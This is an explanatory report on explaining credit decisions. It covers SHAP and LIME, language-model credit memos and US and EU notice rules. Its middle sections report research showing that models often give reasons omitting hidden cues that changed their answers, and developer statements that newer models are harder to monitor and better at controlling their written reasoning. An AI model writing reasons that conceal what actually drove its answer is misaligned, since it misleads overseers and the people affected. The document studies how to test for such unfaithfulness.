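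The researchers then compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on a neural network with seven inputs, trained on data about criminal defendants. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German Credit dataset, perhaps because its 20 inputs allow many more rankings than seven. On that dataset, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* found that three versions of SHAP had the same ten most important inputs, but LIME shared only six of them. The agreement among the SHAP versions is weak evidence that they are right, since they all estimate the same quantity.

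Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model lowers an applicant's predicted risk by one point for every £5,000 of income, and he earns exactly the average. SHAP gives his income a value of zero because it doesn't set him apart from the average applicant. LIME reports the slope, so income may rank as the most important input. An officer needs the slope to decide whether a pay rise would help him, and the SHAP value to understand why he is riskier than most applicants.

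Practitioners don't seem to choose on this basis. Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. They chose the SHAP explanation 67% of the time.

### Inputs that move together

To calculate a Shapley value, the software must fill in the inputs it hasn't yet switched to the applicant's values. The usual shortcut draws them from other people's records as if the inputs were unrelated. This can produce impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its predictions for them may be nonsense, but they still affect the explanation. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland,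 2019) warns that the explanation can be very wrong even for a simple linear model.

*RelShap* (2026) tested a shortcut version of SHAP on a loan model that used age and life stage, where a person's age determines their life stage. For every real applicant, the prediction depended only on age. The researchers then made the model behave more and more oddly on combinations of age and life stage that no applicant could have. As they did so, the shortcut version attributed more of the prediction to life stage.

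The alternative is to fill in only values that realistically occur with the known ones. This causes a different problem, which Merrick and Taly illustrate with a model that recommends removal workers. The model recommends every man and no women, regardless of how well they lift. Among the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The average score is 0.9, so to explain why a man who lifts well scored 1, SHAP divides the remaining 0.1 between his sex and his lifting ability.

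| How the software fills in missing inputs | Being male | Lifting well |
|---|---|---|
| As if the inputs were unrelated | 0.10 | 0 |
| Using only realistic combinations | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In this group, anyone who lifts well must be a man, so the realistic version gives lifting half the credit even though the model never uses it. Someone checking the firm for sex discrimination could conclude that skill mattered as much as sex. Treating the inputs as unrelated gives the right answer here, although the same shortcut failed in the *RelShap* test. It is the better way to find out which inputs the model uses, as long as the model behaves sensibly on impossible cases. The realistic version is better for finding out what each fact indicates about the likely prediction.

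Related inputs also make explanations change when a lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Because the two overlap, one training run might produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another a model that relies mostly on the ratio. A faithful method has to rank income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, while a stable method has to give both models the same ranking. No method can be both faithful and stable unless it ranks the two inputs as tied.

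One study reports that retraining models with a different random starting number produced unstable rankings of input importance in 68% of 77 public datasets. The researchers suggest averaging the importance scores of at least 25 models, which they say reduces reversals in the rankings to below 1% but leaves interchangeable inputs tied.

The conclusion that the main reason for refusing an applicant is a "coin flip" goes further than these results. The rankings measure importance across all applicants, while the reason for one refusal also depends on that person's own income and debts. A lender also makes its decisions with one particular model. If that model relied on income, income is the faithful explanation, even if another training run would have produced a different model. The average over 25 models describes what the data support, but may not describe the model that refused the applicant.

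### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

All these choices let a firm pick the explanation that suits it. In the loan example, the lender could blame the refusal entirely on card use or entirely on a short history, depending on which approved applicant it chose for comparison, and neither statement would be false. Researchers have also shown that firms can design models so that the usual tools give harmless-looking reasons for biased decisions.

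Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations fail when the firm giving them and the person receiving them have opposing interests. A bank that has refused a loan has no incentive to reveal anything the applicant could use to challenge the refusal, and it can choose the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data and the model. In their experiments, a linear model and a random forest trained on the same diabetes data agreed on 94% of predictions, yet the explanation method SHAP could give different reasons for a prediction they shared. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the changes that would reverse a boosted-tree model's decision on a typical applicant would also reverse a logistic regression model's decision.

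The applicant can't tell from the explanation alone whether the bank chose it selectively. An outside examiner could, but only if allowed to run test cases through the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that such an examiner should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing refusal rates between groups. If society won't trust the bank with so much discretion, they argue, the bank should use an interpretable model instead.

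The argument by Bordt and colleagues is strongest against explanations that a bank designs and nobody checks. A regulator could reduce the bank's discretion by fixing the method and the comparison in advance, though it would still have to justify its choice. Direct tests also don't help an applicant who only wants to know what to change. An interpretable model leaves the bank some discretion, because the bank can choose among several equally accurate ones, such as models based on missed phone bills or on low savings. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge knowing of no research on interpretable models in disputes of this kind.

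They also accept that post-hoc explanations are useful when everyone wants the same thing, as when developers look for errors in their own model. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a model of 500 decision trees that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME showed which words the model relied on. Those words reflected a quirk of the dataset and wouldn't help with other texts, a problem that developers couldn't have seen from the accuracy figure.

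Developers can use an explanation to debug a model even if the explanation is incomplete or sometimes wrong. If the explanation tool LIME suggests that a bank's fraud model relies on an odd input, they can remove the input, retrain the model and see what changes. A wrong explanation wastes an afternoon of their time, whereas a refused applicant who relies on one may spend a year improving the wrong thing.

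## Reasons written by language models

The models in the loan examples produce a number, and the lender needs a separate program to explain it. A language model can write a page of reasons along with its recommendation. Staff then always have an explanation, but it is hard to tell whether it is faithful, meaning that it names what actually determined the recommendation.

### From documents to a credit memo

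DBS, Singapore's largest bank, uses language models to help decide how much to lend to companies. Its relationship managers write a credit memo for each loan request. For each memo, they read industry reports, analyse the company's accounts and meet the customer, as the bank's chief executive told The Business Times in 2026. This work takes up to 40% of a relationship manager's time. In August 2026, DBS said it was extending a memo-drafting system from a pilot group of 150 staff to about 1,500, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*.

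These systems usually begin by searching the documents. The software splits them into passages, turns each passage into an embedding like those used for payments, and gives the model the passages most similar to the question. The model then writes notes on these passages. It predicts each new word from all the text so far, including its own notes, so the notes can influence the conclusion. Forrester's *How AI Is Rearchitecting Lending* explains that the finished memo typically describes the borrower, analyses its finances and risks, sets out covenants (conditions the borrower promises to keep) and makes a recommendation.

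DBS divides this work among 70 to 80 agents. The relationship manager uses a chat window to ask the system to justify its conclusions and produce evidence, and a credit manager makes the final decision. Nimish Panchmatia, the bank's chief data and transformation officer, said in Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own* that failures become harder to trace as a chain of agents grows. DBS therefore limits the number of steps and checks the work between stages.

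One agent might summarise a 120-page annual report and leave out a lawsuit mentioned on page 97. A second agent then writes the recommendation from the summary alone. The reasons it gives could faithfully describe how it got from the summary to the recommendation, but someone reading them would still not learn about the lawsuit.

Panchmatia said that some of the system's recommendations "may not have been intuitive straight away to a human", such as those based on what a client's competitors were doing in other countries. Clients sometimes responded warmly, he said, but this is weak evidence that the advice was right.

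Other agents act on a case without recommending a decision. Crosman (2026) reports in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* that an agent at the Canadian-American bank TD gathers missing documents and verifies the data in mortgage applications.

Panchmatia also suggested that financial firms had spent heavily on explainability tools shortly before models that write out their reasoning became cheap. Written reasoning can replace those older tools only if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

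### How written reasoning can mislead

Many current models write a working text, called a "chain of thought", before the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this text can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

| Problem | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model justifies an answer it had already settled on | Add a cue that changes the answer | The reasoning doesn't mention the cue |
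| Writing the text helps the model calculate, but the words don't describe the calculation | Delete or alter steps in the reasoning | The answer stays the same when it should change |
| The exact wording carries information that readers can't see | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning | The model performs worse |

The second problem is possible because the network does another round of calculation for every extra word it writes. A model might therefore do better after writing three paragraphs about a borrower's cash flow, even if its calculation had little to do with cash flow.

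Models can also do a good deal of work without writing out their reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) tested models this way on more than 30,000 questions, then estimated how long a person would need for the tasks that each model got right half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was just over three minutes, and the figure has doubled roughly every year for six years.

The questions covered subjects such as mathematics and coding, not lending. But a loan officer might need only three minutes to assess a short personal application, so a model could plausibly reach a refusal before it writes the first reason. It is much less likely to do so when the application includes a 120-page annual report and a set of accounts.

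### Planting a cue

The usual way to test whether a model's reasons are faithful is to add a cue to the input and check whether the reasons mention it. Suppose a language model recommends that a lender approve 700 applications. The lender runs them again with an added line saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model now recommends refusing 140 of them, and 35 of those 140 memos mention the added line. The other 105 cite income and debts, as they would have without it.

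If the note caused all 140 changes, the rate is 35 in 140, or 25%. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the lender should also run the 700 applications again without the note. If 20 of them change to refusals anyway, the note probably caused only about 120 of the 140 changes, and the rate is closer to 35 in 120, or 29%.

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

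Those models are now old, and even then they may have been more faithful than models without a reasoning stage. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models did substantially better than similar models without that stage, though it used only one type of hint. The paper also cites evidence that a model's private reasoning may be more faithful than the text it shows to users. If so, a credit memo could be a worse guide to how the model reached its recommendation than the private reasoning behind it.

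Testers can also look for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes asking a model two opposite questions and checking whether it gives the same answer to both. A bank could ask whether company A is a worse risk than company B, and then whether B is a worse risk than A. If the model answers yes and cites the companies' accounts both times, the accounts can't have decided both answers. In the paper's tests, reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

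A cue test covers only the cues that somebody thought to plant. Memos written by the lender's model might mention every note from a branch manager but never the effect of an applicant's surname on the result. A low rate of mentioning planted cues also does not mean that most reasons in ordinary memos are false, since most files contain no misleading note.

Some evidence also favours written reasons. Davies and Bearman cite an evaluation of 18 models by Mayne and colleagues, whose title calls it a "positive case" because models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. This is compatible with the cue results, because a memo might correctly list an applicant's debts as counting against him, which would help an officer predict how the model will treat similar debts, and still omit the note that decided the outcome.

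### What developers said in 2026

AI developers read chains of thought mainly to catch models doing something harmful. They call a model "monitorable" if this works. In 2026, the three leading developers all reported that monitoring was getting harder, at least for their most capable models.

OpenAI made the strongest statement, saying that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models and could complete far more tasks without any written reasoning. Its tests also suggested that Astra's reasoning was less faithful than its predecessor's in some situations. Astra was much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. A model would need this ability to hide its reasons deliberately, though having it doesn't mean that the model uses it.

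Anthropic raised similar concerns, particularly about its Mythos models. Its audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less in more capable models. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models but its reasoning remained readable and informative. These accounts come from Davies and Bearman, who point out that most of the evidence comes from the developers' own private tests. The developers also measure faithfulness in different ways, and none reports results for all three problems in the table.

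A bank can't calculate an error rate for credit memos from any of this. But it has reason to repeat its own cue tests whenever the supplier replaces the model, because a new version could write more accurate memos with less faithful reasons.

The bank may also be unable to see the raw reasoning. Developers have a commercial motive to withhold it, since competitors could use it to train their own models. Davies and Bearman want developers to share it with qualified outsiders, such as evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, but don't mention business customers. The bank can still run a cue test on the memos, because it only needs to change the file and read the new memo.

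### Changing the applicant's name

The most direct way to test whether race affects a model's lending advice is to change only the applicant's apparent race. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) did this in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* with 1,500 pairs of invented US mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, location and ratio of loan to house value, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. Both researchers work at the Bank of England, but the paper is a preliminary draft and gives only their own views.

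The main model was Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. It approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The decision differed in only 22 of the 1,500 pairs, with 12 favouring the White-associated name and 10 favouring the Black-associated name. The gap has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a true gap of more than one point is unlikely for applications like these. The model was about equally confident in its decisions for the two groups. Two other open models, from Meta and Alibaba, gave similar results.

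An earlier paper, *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), found larger differences in the mortgage interest rates set by five open models, including older ones from Meta and Mistral. When the prompt gave little information about the applicant, three of the models produced racial gaps of at least 0.131 percentage points, or about $390 a year on a $300,000 loan. A 2022 study by Popick found a gap of 0.131 points before allowing for other differences between borrowers. The models' gaps generally shrank when the prompt included details such as income and loan size, but four of the five models still exceeded the gap that Popick found after allowing for such details.

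The two studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast doesn't prove that newer models are fairer. Gemma 3 is also much smaller than the models that many firms buy. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on preparing and assessing mortgage applications. The models were systematically biased in which applicants they took to be foreign, and the bias was linked to non-English names. The best commercial model scored 80.8% on a measure that penalises both missed items and false ones. A method for adjusting the models' confidence raised the top score to 83.6% and reduced the bias.

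Tripathy and Buckmann made their models answer with a single letter, so the experiment doesn't show what reasons the models would have written. A lender can check for racial bias without written reasons by comparing the decisions on paired applications.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers who have access to a model's internal numbers can try to see what it calculates without relying on what it writes. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of Anthropic's Claude models added 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimated the size of the answer while others worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

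This shows that tracing can catch an unfaithful explanation, at least in simple arithmetic, but it is slow. Anthropic said that it took a few hours of human effort to understand what its tools revealed, even for prompts of only a few dozen words, and an annual report contains tens of thousands of words.

Tripathy and Buckmann also compared Gemma 3's internal numbers for the two applications in each pair and averaged the differences. The average difference grew from layer to layer until just before the end, then almost vanished in the final layer. The model had therefore kept information about race, or something closely related to it, even though its decisions hardly differed.

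To test whether this information could affect a decision, they added multiples of the average difference to the model's internal numbers for 32 approved applicants with White-associated names. In some middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Subtracting the difference for refused applicants with Black-associated names produced few approvals. The pattern was reversed in the Alibaba model, and the method didn't work reliably in the Meta model.

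The researchers conclude that a model can pass a test of its decisions and still contain a bias that matters. Their experiment shows that amplifying the information can change a decision. But the average difference was only about 1% as large as the numbers it was added to, while the strongest amplification changed those numbers by roughly 40%, far more than a name does. As a check, the researchers repeated the test with pairs of names from the same racial group, which had much less effect. However, those differences were smaller before amplification, so the changes they made to the numbers were also smaller.

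They then used a sparse autoencoder to look for where in the network the information was. This is a second network that splits a model's internal numbers into separate features, in the hope that people can name them. At the four layers they examined, none of the features that differed between the two groups had an obvious connection with race. The information may have been spread across many features, or the tool may have been too coarse to isolate it.

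The researchers in this experiment knew what to look for because they had put it there themselves. A loan officer who wants to know why a model recommended refusing a company doesn't know what to look for, and the reason may combine dozens of facts from several documents. For now, researchers can use tracing to test particular suspicions about a model, but it can't supply the reasons for a credit memo.

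### Reasons that staff can check

A written reason can be useful even if it isn't what produced the recommendation. Suppose a language model writes a memo advising against a loan because the company's debt is six times its yearly earnings, and cites page 84 of the annual report. The credit manager can confirm the figure on that page and decide that six times is too much. She then has a good reason to refuse the loan, whatever produced the model's recommendation. People assess arguments from lawyers and salespeople in the same way, without knowing the speaker's motives.

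The model is then closer to a research assistant than an adviser, and its facts need to be right. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos about 30 companies. They split the memos into 77,272 financial claims and checked them against official filings. The filings contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of each agent's claims, but 36.94% to 41.11% of each agent's memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

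The two results are consistent because each memo made about 54 claims. If 1.5% of claims were wrong and the errors were spread randomly across memos, about 56% of memos would contain at least one. The actual share was lower, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain memos. Luo and colleagues classified the errors as mistakes of time, unit, context or concept. A memo might give last year's revenue as this year's, for example, or confuse thousands with millions.

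Checking takes some of the time that banks hope to save. DBS aims to cut the time spent on credit memos and related work by at least 30%. A 30% cut would save nearly five hours a week for a manager who spends 40% of a 40-hour week on this work. At two minutes a claim, checking a memo with 54 claims would take almost two hours, so checking three memos a week would use up the saving unless the target already allows for checking.

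If one of 54 claims is wrong, a manager who spot-checks ten at random has only a 19% chance of finding it. She would do better to check the few figures that would change her decision, such as the debt and earnings in this example.

Someone reading a credit memo needs to compare it with its sources, not just check that it makes sense. *The More the Better?* (2026) tests AI reviewers on 300 credit memos with planted defects. One memo gives an applicant's monthly income as NT$23,200 but calculates a ratio using NT$46,900, which would roughly halve the apparent burden of any debt. An attentive reader could spot that. Other defects come with an internally consistent explanation that contradicts facts elsewhere in the memo, and a language model can easily produce such an explanation.

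A memo can be one-sided even if every claim in it is true. A model that recommends refusing a loan can fill a page with accurate bad news about a healthy company. The manager can ask for the best case for lending, or have a second model review the documents without seeing the first one's recommendation. If she doubts that a stated reason mattered, she can change the relevant figure in the file and run the model again. If it still recommends refusal when the company's debt is only twice its earnings, and now gives weak management as the reason, she should be suspicious of the original reason.

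Checking one memo at a time won't reveal whether a model applies its reasons evenly. Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B have all changed jobs recently and have similar finances. The model recommends refusing 30 from group A and 10 from group B, and gives the job change as the reason each time. An officer who checked all 40 memos against the applicants' records would find nothing to correct. She would have to look at the 160 applicants the model approved despite a recent job change to see the problem.

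## What a refused applicant must be told

A refused applicant usually has only the lender's letter, while an officer who doubts a recommendation can ask for more files. What the applicant needs from the letter depends on what he plans to do next. He may want to know what caused the refusal, what he could change to get the loan next time, or, if he thinks the lender made a mistake, what grounds he has to contest the decision. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations with all three aims in mind, but a single explanation seldom serves them all.

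| What the applicant wants | What helps | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | A faithful account of which inputs raised his predicted risk, and compared with whom | High card use and a short history raised it from 4% to 20% |
| A way to change the outcome | A counterfactual he can act on | Lower card use would bring it down to 6% |
| Grounds to contest | The data the lender used, and a person able to correct the decision | The file omits twenty years of borrowing abroad |

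If the lender tells the man whose file omits his borrowing abroad to "use less of your card limit," he can get the loan by doing so, but he gets no hint that his file is incomplete. The reason "length of credit history" would give him that hint, but an applicant whose record really is short can do little with it except wait. Neither applicant could tell from his own letter whether the lender had approved similar people, which he would need to know if he suspected discrimination.

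### Principal reasons in the United States

US law focuses on the reasons for a refusal. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating its decision. Cohen explains in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so* that the lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send the notice. The notice must either list the reasons or tell the applicant that he has 60 days to ask for them. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

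A lender must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. It can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, publishes an official commentary on the rule. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The CFPB doesn't require a fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the period was too short.

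A lender can follow these rules and still leave the applicant unsure why they were refused. The ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and a steady income. He couldn't establish his legal residency or his right to work, so the bank doubted that the income would continue. The journal advises against giving "insufficient income" or "immigration status" as the reason, because neither was the actual reason. It suggests "unable to determine continuation or stability of income". That is accurate, but it doesn't mention his residency or right to work, so he might respond by sending more payslips.

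When software and an officer share the decision, the commentary requires the lender to give reasons from the stage at which the application failed. Suppose a lender sends everyone with a predicted risk between 5% and 30% to an officer, who refuses an applicant whose risk is 20%. In that case, the notice must draw on both the model's factors and the facts the officer reviewed.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants contest the data. If a report from an outside company contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company, so the applicant knows whom to ask for a correction (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and usually up to four factors that lowered it. But these factors may not be the reasons the lender refused the applicant, so under the CFPB's commentary,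 disclosing them is not a substitute for giving specific reasons.

### Choosing the comparison

In the loan example, the main reason for the refusal depends on which applicants the lender uses for comparison. Under the CFPB commentary, the lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

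The two methods agree in the loan example but would disagree if the lender lowered its limit from 10% to 7%. The table uses Shapley values to divide the applicant's extra risk between the two inputs.

| Lender's limit | Compared with | Card use | Short history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Those who only just passed (high card use only) | 0 | 12 | Short history |
| 10% | All applicants | 2.0 | 8.8 | Short history |
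| 7% | Those who only just passed (short history only) | 14 | 0 | Card use |
| 7% | All applicants | 2.0 | 8.8 | Short history |

With the 7% limit, the lender could truthfully give either input as the main reason. The choice matters to the applicant, because lower card use would reduce his risk to 6% and get him the loan, while a longer history would reduce it only to 8%. If the lender compares him with all applicants, its letter will emphasise his short history, even though a longer one wouldn't be enough to get him the loan.

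The lender could list both inputs here, but with 300 it has to select about four, and the comparison partly determines which ones it tells the applicant about.

The commentary describes these methods in terms of scorecards. With boosted trees, a lender has to divide the prediction among the inputs before it can compare anything. The commentary doesn't say how to do this, or how similar the results have to be. Suppose a lender with the 10% limit compared the applicant only with people who have neither sign. It would rank card use first, by 9 points to 7. Both official methods put the short history first, so the lender might struggle to defend its notice.

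### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

The CFPB addressed black-box models in two circulars. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), said that a lender must give specific reasons even when it uses a complex algorithm, and may not use one that is too complex for it to identify those reasons accurately. A lender could not defend itself by saying that it didn't understand its own model. The circular also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check their accuracy. A lender that copied its reasons from a language model's credit memo would also need to be able to check that they were accurate.

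The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. If a model refused someone because of his profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason to give him, even if the lender believed that the profession affected future income. The circular also discussed lenders that cut credit limits because of where people shop. It cited a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had done this to customers of businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of business.

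Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau withdrew 67 documents that day while it reviewed its guidance, but the withdrawals are "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require it. The circulars stated that they imposed no legal requirements on lenders. The bureau revised Regulation B in April 2026, but the main changes listed in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination, not adverse action notices. The regulation makes no exception for complex models, so the 2022 circular's main conclusion still looks right. The withdrawal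 leaves more doubt about borderline cases, such as the profession example, and about how actively the bureau will enforce the rule. State attorneys general and other regulators can also enforce it.

Colorado is adding rights that are more useful for contesting a decision. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks there must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct errors. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). The man with the incomplete file could use that data to find the gap, but he could not tell from a list of 300 inputs which ones led to the refusal.

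### Two European rulings on credit scores

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

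Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, which raises the question of who makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

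A German court asked whether a credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 when it produces a score. The CJEU held that it does, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court observed that a low score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", as Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports. If producing the score didn't count as a decision, nobody would be both able and required to explain it to the applicant, because the bank that refused the loan didn't know how the score was calculated and the agency that did know hadn't officially decided anything.

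Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected even if they never invoke it. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the German court to decide whether national law provided an exemption.

The ruling makes it harder for a firm to avoid Article 22 by having someone sign off on each result. The court did not specify how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it, but an officer who overrides two recommendations in 500 would have difficulty arguing that she doesn't draw strongly on the scores.

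The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), was about what the person must be told. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The agency provided nothing more, yet the authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the agency had done enough.

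The woman went to another court in Vienna, which asked the CJEU what information the agency owed her. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed a list that included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency assigned to each of her characteristics, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

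The CJEU ruled that a credit agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The applicant must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard. The court suggested that a firm could tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

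If a firm claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. Austria could not keep a law that, as a rule, denied access if it would reveal a business secret.

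The shorter explanation is much easier to understand than the expert's list, but harder to verify. The woman could have recalculated her score with the formula and her own values, and she might have noticed from other people's scores that the agency treated similar people differently. Under the ruling, she may have to rely on an official to check these things.

### Newer European rights

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. When a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance for the applicant to give their own view, and a review of the assessment and the decision.

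The directive gives an applicant these rights whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if an officer has read his whole file. Under the GDPR, he might have to argue that the software had in effect made the decision alone.

A human reviewer can do a great deal for the man with twenty years of missing records, but less for an applicant whose data are complete and correct, because she then has no new facts to challenge the model's figure of 20%.

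The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. Suppliers will have to give lenders enough information to interpret the software's output. Lenders will have to tell applicants that they use it and assign competent people to oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Article 86 of the Act gives people the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already give them that right. It could therefore matter most for mortgages, when an officer makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions don't apply.

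### Lawful notices that explain little

Inputs that predict well for no obvious reason are a good test of these rules. In the footprint study, customers who mistyped their email address were much more likely to default. Suppose an American lender refuses someone mainly for this mistake.

The CFPB commentary covers a very similar case. A lender must disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. "Error in email address" would therefore probably be lawful, while "application information" would be too vague. The applicant would know the cause and could correct it in a few seconds, but he wouldn't know whether the lender thought he was careless, dishonest or likely to miss its reminders, and the lender might not know either.

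A European shop could tell the customer that it would have let her pay by invoice if she had typed her address correctly. This is the sort of statement the CJEU suggested, and she would understand it, but it wouldn't explain why people who make typing errors default more often. Regulation B and the GDPR require firms to account for what their model did with a person's data, but not to find out why the pattern in the data exists.

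This matters most to applicants who don't fit the pattern the software relies on. If the software mistakes an unusual surname in a customer's email address for a typing error, she can object. But a customer who did mistype his address has no error to dispute, even if he has never missed a payment, because everything in the refusal letter is true.

Notices can also be uninformative when many small factors add up. If an applicant falls 40 points short on a long scorecard by losing half a point on each of 80 lines, a notice giving four accurate reasons would account for only 2 of those points, and fixing all four problems would still leave him 38 points short.

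The rules are stricter about inputs that nobody can name. If a refusal depended mainly on one of the unlabelled numbers that a network calculates from payment histories, the lender would have no specific reason to give the applicant. It might be able to trace the number back to certain payments, such as several cash withdrawals just before payday, and check that removing them changed the prediction. If it couldn't, Regulation B would seem to prevent it from using the model to refuse people.

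### Secrecy and gaming

A credit agency's interest in keeping its methods from competitors is a weak reason to withhold an individual explanation, because a letter that names four of a model's 300 inputs reveals little about the model. A competitor could learn much more from thousands of counterfactuals and the applications they relate to, but a single applicant can't collect those.

Secrecy is a better argument against the Vienna expert's proposal to disclose a full formula. The CJEU's solution lets an official examine the formula without publishing it, but this may be slow. The woman in the Dun & Bradstreet case won her first judgment in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

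A lender may also be unable to write refusal notices if its supplier won't disclose how its software reaches a score. An American lender must give the applicant specific reasons even if the supplier sends it only a percentage. Before signing the contract, the lender would do best to insist that the supplier provide the factors behind each score.

Gaming the model is a more serious problem. Suppose applicants with both warning signs learn that lower card use would get them a loan. Some will pay off their debts and may become safer borrowers. Others may move the balance to a new card that doesn't yet appear in the credit agency's file. The model would then count only their short history as a warning sign and predict a 6% risk, when their real risk is still 20%.

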